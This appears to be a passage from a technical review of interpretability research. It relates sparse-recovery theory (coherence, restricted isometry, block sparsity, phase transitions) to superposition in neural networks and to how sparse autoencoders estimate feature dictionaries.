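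*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that the cosine similarity between token directions in the output layers of language models falls as 1/√m, as it would for random directions. But coherence depends on the largest overlap, and typical overlaps are a poor guide to it. If the token directions of GPT-2 small were random except that every token had a partner with an overlap of 0.95, the average squared overlap would rise by only about 1.4 per cent, yet the coherence bound would guarantee recovery of only one active feature.

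Overlap also depends on which features are active together. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures cumulative coherence, also called the Babel function, in dictionaries for four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT). For an autoencoder that selects features by matching pursuit, it reports different values for the whole dictionary and for the features selected on one input. Higher values mean more overlap, but the paper gives the selected features higher values and still calls them incoherent, so it is unclear which set overlaps more.

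### One nearly identical pair

The classical conditions are so strict that altering one column of a random dictionary can greatly weaken their guarantees. If w₂ in the example layer is replaced by a near copy of w₁, with an overlap of 0.9998 and a distance of 0.02 between them, coherence guarantees recovery of only one active feature instead of five. Restricted isometry previously guaranteed recovery of 12 or 14, but now guarantees none because δ₂ = 0.9998. Removing either of the two columns restores the old guarantees.

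The effect on basis pursuit is much narrower. A random support of 64 features contains both copies about once in a million inputs. If only one copy is active, or both are active with the same sign, a dual certificate typically still exists and recovery is exact. Recovery fails when the copies have opposite signs. For example, setting them to 1 and −1 gives an activation vector of length 0.02. The least-squares solution reproduces this activation vector with coefficients whose magnitudes sum to at most about 1.7, while those of the true feature vector sum to 2. Basis pursuit minimizes this sum, so it does not return the true vector.

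The classical conditions correctly indicate that the uniform guarantee for two signed features is lost. However, the loss is confined to one pair of features and usually disappears if feature values are never negative, and the conditions do not show either fact.

Noise makes the two copies harder to tell apart, because activating the first instead of the second moves the activations by only 0.02. A small error can therefore assign the value to the wrong feature, although the sum of the two values remains well determined. A one-step readout has trouble even when only one copy is active. If each feature is read along its own direction, the inactive copy reads 0.9998 when the other has the value 1. A reading direction that ignores one copy but reads the other at full strength needs a length of 50, and interference from 62 other active features then has a standard deviation of about 6. *From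 Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that a dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input, which is too optimistic for a one-step readout.

Coherence detects the pair immediately, but a check of 10,000 random groups of 128 features would have a 96 per cent chance of missing it. The leverage measure rises by only about two parts in a million. Borobia and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a dictionary made of several copies of the same perpendicular directions is exactly at the floor, although no decoder can distinguish the copies.

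Coherence and restricted isometry of the whole dictionary are therefore too strict to determine whether recovery is possible for learned matrices. Even the null space property, which is necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every vector of a given sparsity, can fail because of sign combinations that never occur. A more informative test uses the supports and signs that real inputs produce, and merges nearly identical directions when the network's task does not require distinguishing them.

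### Measuring an estimated dictionary

These tests require W, which researchers can only estimate for a trained language model. If they use a sparse autoencoder's decoder as the estimate, the properties they find may come from the model or from the method. For example, the autoencoder may represent one feature with two nearly identical directions, a pair that the model itself may not have. Tests that recover planted vectors have the same problem because they use the same estimate.

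Good scores on other evaluations are limited evidence that the overlaps in a sparse autoencoder's decoder reflect what the model learned. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their decoder directions could barely move from their random starting values. The overlaps between those directions would look almost random whatever the model had learned.

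Borobia and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by comparing a pair of autoencoders for each of ten layers of SmolLM2-135M. EleutherAI, a research group, had trained one of each pair on the real model and the other, with the same method, on a randomly initialised copy. Only the autoencoders trained on the real model were clearly above the floor, at 1.0105 or more. The excess therefore depends on what the model learned, at least in this model. But the comparison doesn't show that the decoder's columns are the model's features. Some columns may even belong to features that are never active. Such columns affect every leverage score but nothing that the autoencoder computes.

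The analyst also chooses n, so the number of features per dimension in a decoder does not measure a property of the model. For one layer of Pythia-160m, dictionaries with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 features per dimension have ratios of 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073, which are too similar to favor one size. Using the network's own weight matrices avoids the estimation step but still requires assuming that each token or neuron is one feature.

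W is known only in toy networks. Sparse autoencoders trained on these networks' activations would give estimated dictionaries to compare with the true ones. The differences in overlaps, leverage scores and recovery rates would show how much the estimator changes each measurement.

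## Structured and correlated sparsity

Recovery theorems usually either allow any k positions to be active (uniform guarantees) or assume the k positions are drawn at random, with every choice equally likely (many typical-case guarantees). Real features fit neither assumption well. Some tend to occur together, such as French text and mentions of Paris. Others exclude each other, since a text entirely in French cannot also be entirely in German. Some form hierarchies, since a text that mentions a terrier also mentions a dog and an animal. Some features are also far more common than others.

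These regularities reduce the number of supports that a decoder has to distinguish, which can lower the number of dimensions it needs. But they also make the same features interfere with one another repeatedly, which makes recovery worse for a decoder that treats them as independent.

### Counting the supports that occur

The logarithm in the k log(n/k) count comes from the number of possible supports. If the 64 active features in the example layer can be any of the 65,536, there are C(65,536, 64) possible supports, and specifying one takes about 728 bits. If the features instead come in 8,192 fixed blocks of eight, and eight blocks are active, there are only C(8,192, 8) supports, and specifying one takes about 89 bits.

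| Which 64 of the 65,536 features can be active | Bits to specify a support |
|---|---|
| Any 64 | 728 |
| Exactly one from each of 64 groups of 1,024 | 640 |
| 32 of the 1,024 most common features and 32 others | 595 |
| A connected part of a binary tree, including its root | at most 118 |
| Eight blocks of eight | 89 |

Blocks and trees save many bits here, while mutual exclusion and unequal frequencies save relatively few. In the tree hierarchy, a feature can be active only if its parent is. Each new active feature must therefore be a child of one that is already active, which puts an upper limit on the number of possible active sets that does not depend on n. The saving shrinks as features have more children. With b children per feature, the number of bits grows roughly as k log b, so a broad, shallow hierarchy saves little compared with letting any k features be active.

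Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, built a recovery theory on such counts. They start from a theorem of Blumensath and Davies, which applies the earlier union bound only to the supports that can occur. If there are L of these, a suitably random W preserves the squared lengths of all vectors on them to within a factor of 1 ± δ, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, when

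m ≥ (2/(cδ²)) · (ln(2L) + k ln(12/δ) + t),

where c is a positive constant. For δ = 0.5 and t near zero, the second bracket is about 709 with free placement and 266 with blocks of eight. The number of bits falls by a factor of eight, but the sufficient number of dimensions falls only by a factor of about 2.7. The term k ln(12/δ) remains because the decoder still has to determine 64 separate values once it has found the support.

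For blocks of size J, the required number of dimensions is of order

k + (k/J) log(n/k),

compared with k log(n/k) for free placement. Once J exceeds log(n/k), which is about 7 in the example layer, this is proportional to k. For tree-structured supports, Baraniuk and colleagues also obtain order k, without the logarithm.

### The decoder has to use the structure

To benefit from these counts, Baraniuk and colleagues modify iterative decoders such as CoSaMP. In each round, CoSaMP takes the inner product of every feature direction with the part of the activations not yet explained, and selects the features with the largest results. It adds these features to its current support, refits all the values by least squares and keeps the k largest. The modified decoder replaces both selections with a search for the best support that the model permits. For blocks, it sums the squared values within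 each block and keeps the blocks with the largest totals.

In one test, a block decoder recovered a signal with 4,096 entries, of which six blocks of 64 were active, from 960 measurements, or 2.5 per active entry. Ordinary CoSaMP added false entries and shrank the true ones. For piecewise cubic signals with tree-structured supports, a tree decoder achieved near-perfect recovery with 3k measurements, compared with 5k for ordinary CoSaMP. When the signal length doubled, ordinary CoSaMP needed about k more measurements, while the tree decoder needed no more.

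The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It requires δ ≤ 0.1 for every sum of four permitted vectors. In the example layer, a sum of four vectors with one active block each involves 32 random directions, and δ for a typical group of 32 exceeds 0.1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee recovery of even one active block.

A decoder that relies on structure can also fail when the structure is absent. Baraniuk and colleagues prove that small departures from the model cause only small errors. For arbitrary inputs, however, the decoder again needs about k log(n/k) measurements, and even then its error is only guaranteed to be comparable to that of the best approximation within the model. If 64 features are active in 64 different blocks, a decoder that returns only eight blocks misses at least 56 of them, no matter how many dimensions the layer has.

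### Phase transitions for blocks

Basis pursuit does not use block structure, so with Gaussian directions its typical-case threshold in the example layer stays at about 673 active features even if features always activate in blocks of eight.

Block structure strengthens the uniform guarantee, even for ordinary basis pursuit. In *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity*, Zhang and Liu (2024) propose counting only the faces that the block structure permits in Donoho and Tanner's formula, since the angles around each face do not change. With 37 active blocks of eight, or 296 features, there are about 10¹⁹¹ permitted choices of support and signs. At 300 active features, basis pursuit fails on only about one choice in 10²⁵⁰. A single random W should therefore recover every block-sparse vector of this size, whereas the limit was about 177 active features when they could appear anywhere.

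A decoder that uses the blocks can also pass the typical-case threshold. The group LASSO replaces each feature's magnitude in the penalty with the length of its whole block. The corresponding step in approximate message passing, block soft thresholding, shortens a block by τ or sets it to zero if its length is less than τ. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari show that the threshold still equals the worst-case mean squared error of the denoising step, as it did for single features. If a share p of the blocks is active and each has size B, this gives

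m/n = min over τ ≥ 0 of {p(B + τ²) + (1 − p) E[(‖g‖₂ − τ)₊²]} / B,

where g is a vector of B independent standard normal values. At m/n = 1/16 and B = 8, the solution is p ≈ 0.023, which is about 188 active blocks or 1,500 active features.

| Decoder, random directions, m/n = 1/16 | Active features at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | 673 |
| Block soft thresholding, blocks of eight | about 1,500 |
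| Block soft thresholding, very large blocks | about 2,080 |
| James–Stein shrinkage, very large blocks | approaches 4,096 |

For very large blocks, the formula for block soft thresholding reduces to m/n = 2p − p², or about two dimensions per active feature when p is small. Donoho and colleagues show that James–Stein shrinkage approaches the ideal of one dimension per active feature. It does better because it hardly shrinks blocks with large values. But no rule for these blocks can typically recover more than 4,096 active features, because the values within a block can vary independently. Recovering more requires redundancy in the values themselves.

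### Interference that adds up

A one-step readout that ignores correlation can fail much more often than you would expect from its average interference. Suppose that four features each have an overlap of 0.15 with a fifth, absent feature, and that the readout reports the fifth as active above 0.5. Any three of the four contribute 0.45, which is below the threshold, but all four contribute 0.6 and cause a false detection. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs independently, this happens once in 100 million inputs. If they always occur together, it happens once in 100. The directions, densities and average interference are the same in both cases.

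Correlation can cause larger readout errors when training has also aligned the directions of related features. Suppose 64 features are active at value 1 in the example layer, and each overlaps with an absent feature by about 1/64. Random overlaps largely cancel, but if all 64 are positive, they add up to about 1 and the absent feature reads as fully active. The typical-case readout bound does not rule this out, because it assumes that the support is chosen independently of W.

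When the dictionary is random and independent of the data, the bound holds for each particular support, even one made of correlated features. Correlation changes how the errors are distributed. The two or so false detections per input fall on different features each time if supports vary independently, whereas if the same 64 features always occur together, the same two or so absent features are falsely detected every time that combination appears.

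The number of active features also becomes less predictable. If features are independent and 64 are active on average, the standard deviation is 8, and practically no input has 128 or more active features. If the features instead come in bundles of 64, with one bundle active on average, more than a quarter of inputs have at least 128 active features.

### How toy networks arrange correlated features

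Training can adapt the directions to these patterns. Elhage and colleagues tested this with two kinds of feature set in the ReLU toy model. In a correlated set, the features are either all zero or all active, but their active values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

When the networks had enough room, they stored correlated features along perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed these features close together, so that the interference between them was positive. With still less, they merged the features into one direction that represents their sum. Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions.

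A calculation for two features in one dimension explains why. Let the active values a and b be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the features are always active together, there are three main options:

- Storing both along the same direction, with weights of 1/√2, makes both outputs (a + b)/2. The total squared error is (a − b)²/2, which averages 1/12.
- Storing them in opposite directions makes both outputs wrong by the smaller of the two values, for an average total error of 1/3.
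- Storing only one of them also costs about 1/3 when the features are rare.

Merging therefore has a quarter of the error of the alternatives. But if the two features are never active together, storing them in opposite directions and applying a ReLU causes no error.

The arrangement also persisted in a larger network with two sets of correlated features. The features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. In another experiment, with two sets of three features in three dimensions, training often placed the features at the corners of an octahedron, each opposite one from the other set. Elhage and colleagues suggest that methods that assume no superposition, such as principal component analysis, might therefore be valid on inputs that activate only one set.

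The octahedron has a coherence of 1 because its directions come in opposite pairs. But the three directions in each set are perpendicular, so a one-step readout with a ReLU recovers a set's values exactly if only that set is active.

When features share a direction, recovery depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with three correlated pairs of features. When the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction. Once a pair has fully collapsed, the activations contain only the sum of its two values, so no decoder can recover them separately.

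### When interference helps

These toy models use a few artificial correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trains the same kind of network on data that has correlations from real text but whose features are still known. Each feature stands for one of the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word occurs there and 0 otherwise. The training set contains about 1.6 million inputs.

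Their main finding is that interference from correlated words can improve a reading. The simplest case is two features that always have the same value. If both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension, each reading receives half its value from its own feature and half from the other, and both are exact. More generally, suppose that the feature values, measured from their averages, always lie in a subspace of m dimensions. A linear network can then reproduce them perfectly, and the interference on feature i is

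(1 − ‖wᵢ‖₂²) xᵢ.

It is proportional to the true value and supplies exactly the part that the feature's own direction lacks. This recovery depends on redundant values rather than sparsity, so any number of features can be active. The earlier limit of m/n on the average R² of a linear readout doesn't apply here because it assumed uncorrelated features.

Real text is only approximately redundant, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can filter out part of it, and this filtering can work alongside the linear solution in the same network. Prieto and colleagues argue that a very narrow layer and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favour the linear solution. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features, compared with only m in the linear solution.

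A small experiment supports this account. Its 12 features stood for the months, and neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the feature directions in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it stored the features as opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

The networks trained on text formed similar structures. With 200 dimensions, words on related subjects, such as sports, pointed in similar directions. This clustering was weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near the months it occurs with. December therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel. Prieto and colleagues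 found the same kinds of structure using a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had already appeared.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. This is weak evidence that interference helps, because common words may each receive nearly a whole dimension and so be easy to read anyway. The results for rarer words are more convincing. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when each word was the only active feature. In 81 per cent of the validation inputs containing "Beatles", the decoder read the word better than when it appeared alone. Related words supply much of the evidence that "Beatles" is present, and the negative bias prevents a false detection when they occur without it.

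In a network with 800 dimensions and a required R² of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 still required a nonlinear decoder.

Orderly geometry can also arise without correlated inputs. Networks trained to add numbers modulo 113 arrange the numbers in circles even though no two numbers occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the task, which requires the network to represent the sine and cosine of an angle. Orderly geometry also doesn't guarantee that a feature is readable. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters, so a word can be placed near related words even when the network can't reliably recover whether it is present.

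### More capacity or unreadable combinations

One reading of these results is that networks can store more than the classical counts suggest, because those counts include combinations that never occur. For blocks of eight, about one in 2⁶³⁹ of all supports with 64 active features is permitted. Making the other supports readable does nothing to reduce the average error that a network is trained on. On this reading, it is unreasonable to require a uniform guarantee over every support.

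The other interpretation is that the network gained this capacity by representing rare combinations of words less accurately. The shared directions that strengthen its output for "Beatles" in an article on pop music weaken that output in an article on something else. For "Christmas", the output was only 0.2 when no other word was active, instead of the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff for avoiding false detections in contexts where the word is likely but absent.

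Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different inputs. The extra capacity is real for text that resembles the training data, but it may not extend to unusual text. Good average accuracy on held-out text from the same source doesn't show whether it does, because unusual combinations of features are rare in that text too. Someone who wants to detect such a combination, such as a familiar topic in an unfamiliar setting, needs to test it directly.

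The loss is more serious if the information is missing than if it is only hard to read. If two features have merged into one direction, no decoder can separate them. But suppose the direction for "Beatles" is short and not parallel to any other. If W is known and there is no noise, basis pursuit with each magnitude weighted by the length of its direction can recover the word exactly when it appears alone, even though the network's own readout fails. Noise reduces this advantage, because the same noise causes an error in the recovered value five times as large for a direction of length 0.2 as for one of length 1.

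The word networks would allow a direct test of this difference, since both W and the true features are known. Researchers could build inputs from words that rarely occur together, vary how unusual the combinations are, and compare the network's readout with basis pursuit. If both fail on the same inputs, training has probably discarded the information. If only the readout fails, the activations still contain the rare combination.

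## Recovering features from outside: sparse autoencoders and unknown dictionaries

Unlike researchers studying the word networks, an analyst of a trained language model has only the activation vectors, recorded on many inputs, and therefore faces two problems. Sparse inference means finding the feature values for one input when W is known, and the recovery theorems all concern this problem. Dictionary learning means estimating W as well. The usual approach is to look for a dictionary D, and a sparse code y for each input, that minimise

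Σ (½‖h − Dy‖₂² + λ‖y‖₁),

where the sum runs over the inputs and no column of D may be longer than 1. Without this limit, longer columns would allow smaller codes and so evade the penalty. Standard algorithms alternate between improving the codes for a fixed D and improving D for fixed codes.

### What the data must contain

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish identifying the codes from identifying the dictionary. If the dictionary W is known and satisfies restricted isometry, each activation vector has at most one k-sparse code, but this guarantee doesn't identify W. For any invertible n-by-n matrix M, the dictionary WM with feature values M⁻¹x produces the same activations as W with x. Requiring sparsity excludes most choices of M, because they make the new feature values dense. The order of the features, and the scale and sign of each,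 always remain undetermined.

The supports also have to vary. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active together, with values that vary independently and can have either sign. Their activations fill a plane, and many other pairs of directions span the same plane. If feature 1 also occurs with feature 3, those activations fill a second plane, and the two planes meet along w₁. But if features 1 and 2 only occur together, no amount of data is enough to identify their separate directions within the plane. If their values also keep a constant ratio, the data contain only one combined direction.

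A count of equations and unknowns gives a rough minimum for the number of inputs N. The activations supply Nm numbers. The unknowns are m − 1 numbers for each unit direction and k values for each input, so we need

N ≥ (m − 1)n / (m − k).

For the example layer with 64 active features, this is 66,560 inputs, which is easy to collect. But a feature that is active on one token in ten million will appear only about 100 times in a billion tokens. Having enough inputs also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can find W. The method of intersecting subspaces needs at least k + 1 inputs with the same support, since any k vectors fit in some k-dimensional subspace. If features activate independently, with 64 of 65,536 active at a time, the same support almost never recurs. Practical algorithms therefore have to estimate directions and codes together, and they can converge to a poor dictionary.

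### A one-step encoder with a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary D along with a fixed encoder that predicts the codes:

y = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dy + c.

The rows of E are reading directions, and the columns of D are estimates of the storing directions. The nonlinearity σ is often ReLU. Two common alternatives are JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and TopK, which keeps only the largest k values. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction ĥ while keeping y sparse.

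Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and those that optimisation would find for each input separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal sparse code for every activation vector.

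O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a ReLU encoder cannot achieve this when two or more features can be active and n exceeds m, even if W satisfies restricted isometry. The proof is simplest for nonnegative features and no bias. Let R = EW, so the encoder computes ReLU(Rx). If feature i alone has the value 1, output i must be 1, so Rᵢᵢ = 1. If feature j also has the value 1, output i must stay at 1, so Rᵢᵢ + Rᵢⱼ = 1 and Rᵢⱼ = 0. This holds for every pair, so R must be the n-by-n identity matrix, which is impossible because the identity has rank n and R has rank at most m, which is less than n.

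The condition that two features can be active at once is necessary, because with three directions at 120°, ReLU(WᵀWx) recovers any single nonnegative feature exactly. O'Neill and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse vector in a single pass. It doesn't bound the size of the gap, which could be negligible on typical inputs.

### Measuring the gap

O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features per input. They matched learned features to true ones and measured the average correlation between their values. They compared the sparse autoencoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose encoder has at least one hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which optimises the codes iteratively.

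With the true codes as training targets, the widest MLP reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. The advantage grew slightly in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The larger test is more informative because its k/m of 0.1 is well below the Donoho–Tanner threshold of about 0.24. In the small test, k/m is 0.375 and the threshold is 0.385, so even basis pursuit would often fail.

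When the methods had the true dictionary but not the codes, optimising each code from the autoencoder's initial estimate gave the best results. This advantage disappeared when they also had to learn the dictionary. Optimising codes with the autoencoder's own dictionary then did about as well as using its encoder, while sparse coding learned a better dictionary and did more than 10 per cent better. Part of that lead may come from the test data, because the active values were drawn from a normal distribution and an encoder ending in a ReLU cannot output the negative half.

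O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions. The iterative encoder, a locally competitive algorithm, took 100 optimisation steps per batch. To score a feature, GPT-4o wrote a description of it from examples that activated it, and a second instance of the model used the description to predict which other examples would activate it. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of these predictions.

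| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average active features | Features never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP had a lower error with fewer active features, so a more expressive encoder can help on real activations. It is less clear whether iteration helps, because the iterative encoder had the largest error but used about half as many features, and O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it for this scale. The F1 scores don't show whether any method found the model's own features, since a direction that mixes several features can still be easy to describe.

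### Encoders that subtract what they have explained

Two more recent autoencoders build residual correction into the encoder. The matching-pursuit autoencoder from *From Flat to Hierarchical* starts with y = 0 and the residual r = h, leaving aside the constant c. At each step it finds the direction dⱼ with the largest inner product with r, and then updates

yⱼ ← yⱼ + ⟨dⱼ, r⟩, r ← r − ⟨dⱼ, r⟩dⱼ.

Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, matching pursuit doesn't refit the values it chose earlier. Each step reduces ‖r‖₂² by exactly ⟨dⱼ, r⟩², and if the directions span the activation space, the residual tends to zero, so steps can be added after training. In a small language model trained on simple stories, the error kept falling beyond the 100 steps used in training, while a TopK autoencoder's error rose when it kept more than 100 features. But the same guarantee holds for random directions that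 span the space, so a falling error is not evidence that the features are correct.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests autoencoders on synthetic data whose 20 true features are known. Eleven are parents, three of which have three children each, and a child can be active only when its parent is. Standard ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders (BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a whole batch) showed feature absorption, in which the learned direction for a child also contains its parent. The matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered all the directions when siblings overlapped by 0 or 0.3, but only partly at 0.6 and poorly at 0.9.

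However, this test has 20 features in 20 dimensions, so a one-step encoder could read all of them exactly, and the standard autoencoders' failure must come from how they were trained. If a parent and child feature have perpendicular directions and are both active at 1, representing them separately takes activations that sum to 2, while a single unit direction along their sum needs an activation of only √2. A sparsity penalty therefore rewards absorption. The matching-pursuit autoencoder had no fixed sparsity target in this test, so we can't attribute its success to the sequential encoder alone.

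On four vision models, with 25 learned features per dimension, the matching-pursuit autoencoder explained more variance than standard autoencoders with the same number of active features. The features in its dictionaries overlapped more overall, but the ones it selected for a single input overlapped less.

Vompa instead adapts iterative hard thresholding. Its encoder, IHT-SAE, starts from a TopK autoencoder's one-step estimate and repeats the hard-thresholding update described earlier, with D in place of W. After each update, it keeps the k largest entries and applies a ReLU. A separate step size for each iteration is learned during training. Matching pursuit needs at least k steps to find k features because it adds at most one per step. IHT-SAE adjusts all the values together and can use any number of steps.

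Vompa compared the encoders on one layer of a vision model (CLIP ViT-Base) and one layer of a language model (Qwen3-4B). All the autoencoders had four features per dimension and kept at most 32 active. The loss columns show how much the model's own loss increased when the reconstruction replaced the activations, averaged over three training runs.

| Encoder | CLIP: R² | CLIP: added loss | Qwen: R² | Qwen: added loss |
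|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

Both iterative encoders clearly improved on the one-step encoder for CLIP. For Qwen, iterative hard thresholding (IHT-SAE) made no clear difference after four iterations and did worse after eight or more, while matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half. Sixteen iterations of IHT-SAE take about as much computation as 32 steps of matching pursuit, so matching pursuit's advantage is not due to extra computation. R² was almost the same for all the encoders on Qwen, so it is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction preserves what the model uses.

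Vompa attributes the difference to how quickly the active values decay when sorted by size. A few very large values dominate in Qwen, and matching pursuit can subtract them before looking for smaller ones. The values are more even in CLIP.

A short calculation shows why decay helps. Suppose the active values are 1, α, α², and so on, with α < 1, and no two unit directions overlap by more than μ. The strongest feature's inner product with h is at least 1 − μα/(1 − α), and an inactive feature's is at most μ/(1 − α) in magnitude. The first choice is therefore an active feature whenever

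μ(1 + α)/(1 − α) < 1.

For α = 1/2, this requires only μ < 1/3, no matter how many features are active. With 32 equal values, the coherence condition requires μ < 1/63.

The evidence for this explanation is still limited. Vompa tested only one language model and one vision model, which differ in much more than decay. The measured values also come from the learned codes, and matching pursuit tends to produce codes that decay quickly. A better test would vary the decay in synthetic data while holding the dictionary fixed.

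### New combinations of features

An encoder can also fail when features it was trained on occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues train on inputs where features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 are active together, and test on inputs where features 1 and 3 are active together.

The three directions at 120° show how an encoder can fail this test. Take the reading direction b₁ = (1, 1/√3), which gives

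ReLU(⟨b₁, h⟩) = ReLU(x₁ − x₃).

For nonnegative features, this reading of feature 1 is exact on every training input. It returns x₁ when features 1 and 2 are active, and 0 when features 2 and 3 are active. But when features 1 and 3 both equal 1, it returns 0 instead of 1. Nonnegative basis pursuit with the same W recovers both values exactly, because it doesn't rely on which features occurred together in training.

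Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced parts of the sparse autoencoder to find out why it had failed on the new combinations in their experiments. With the true dictionary, an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding called FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tested. With the autoencoder's learned dictionary, FISTA still recovered them less well. Most of the failure therefore came from the dictionary, whose directions were far from the true ones. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that optimising the codes helped with the true dictionary but not with a learned one.

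Errors in the dictionary and errors in inference need different remedies. If training has merged two features into one direction of D, a better decoder will still return the merged feature. Iteration can repair the encoder's mistakes when D is correct. In the example with b₁, the one-step encoder fails even though the dictionary is correct, so improving the dictionary won't always be enough for such an encoder.

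Classical dictionary learning with FISTA produced better dictionaries than autoencoders on small problems, but both methods failed when there were many features. The true features of real activations are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well a few learned features could classify text. High accuracy on this test shows that the codes are useful, but not that the dictionary is correct. For Pythia-70M, FISTA with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat classifiers trained on the raw activations. For Gemma-2-2B, it outperformed TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets.

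### Is there a true dictionary to find?

Autoencoders that differ only in size or random starting weights often learn different features. This may mean that the activations have no preferred dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show how these differences could arise even if a preferred dictionary exists.

Suppose that a dictionary W with n unit directions describes every activation vector exactly, using at most k nonnegative features, and doesn't shrink any 2k-sparse vector by more than a fixed factor. Suppose also that the inputs vary enough that, for every set of k features, their values don't all fall within finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Peng and colleagues prove that any exact dictionary meeting the corresponding condition on shrinking must use at least k features on some input. If it has the same n and k, it must be W with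 its columns reordered. If it has fewer than n directions, it must use at least 2k features on some input. In the example layer with k = 64, such a dictionary with even one fewer than the 65,536 directions would need at least 128 active features on some input.

Their illustration is a vocabulary with a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk". That word describes the scene briefly, but describing a tree on its own takes a second word that removes the sidewalk. The proof links each true direction to the directions in the rival dictionary needed to reconstruct it. If the rival dictionary always uses fewer than 2k features, then each true direction can be paired with a different rival direction through these links, so the rival dictionary has at least n directions.

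No finite dataset is rich in this sense when k is at least 2, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. The condition also covers every set of k features, so features that never occur together violate it. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model, and researchers can't check its assumptions directly in a trained network.

Peng and colleagues derive testable predictions from a second theorem. If atomic features exist, a dictionary that is too small, but trained close to its best possible error with a suitable sparsity, should recover the most common ones. This assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without each other feature, and a further theorem extends the result to hierarchies. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models:

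- Features of small autoencoders should persist in larger ones. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes.
- Autoencoders trained on different data should share features that are common in both datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis.
- Large autoencoders should recover both parents and children. In three hierarchies, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes, and some parent features disappeared at intermediate sizes before returning.

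The reappearance of parent features is the most informative result, because many researchers expected features only to split as autoencoders grow. But autoencoders can also agree because they share a training method, which could produce the same absorbed directions each time. Repeating the comparison on randomly initialised models would show how much agreement the method produces on its own.

### Features that the next layer cannot read

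Even with the correct dictionary, recovering a feature from h doesn't show that the next layer can read it, because the analyst may correct an estimate hundreds of times, while the next layer has only a one-step readout. With 100 active features among a million, basis pursuit with random directions typically needs about 1,300 dimensions. Vompa's bound for a one-step readout with every error below 0.5 requires about 15,000. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, an analyst could recover all the values even though a one-step readout would probably misread some of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues get 920 and 20,000 dimensions in a similar comparison that sets unspecified constants in the growth rates to one.

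The reverse inference also fails, because a one-step autoencoder may miss a feature that the next layer reads well. The autoencoder's learned dictionary may be wrong, or its training may have favoured other features.

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value and observe the effect on later layers. In superposition, this test needs a control, because moving the activations h along wᵢ also changes the readings of other features whose reading directions overlap with wᵢ. The control changes those other readings by the same amounts but leaves the reading of feature i unchanged. If the output responds the same way to both changes, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses feature i.
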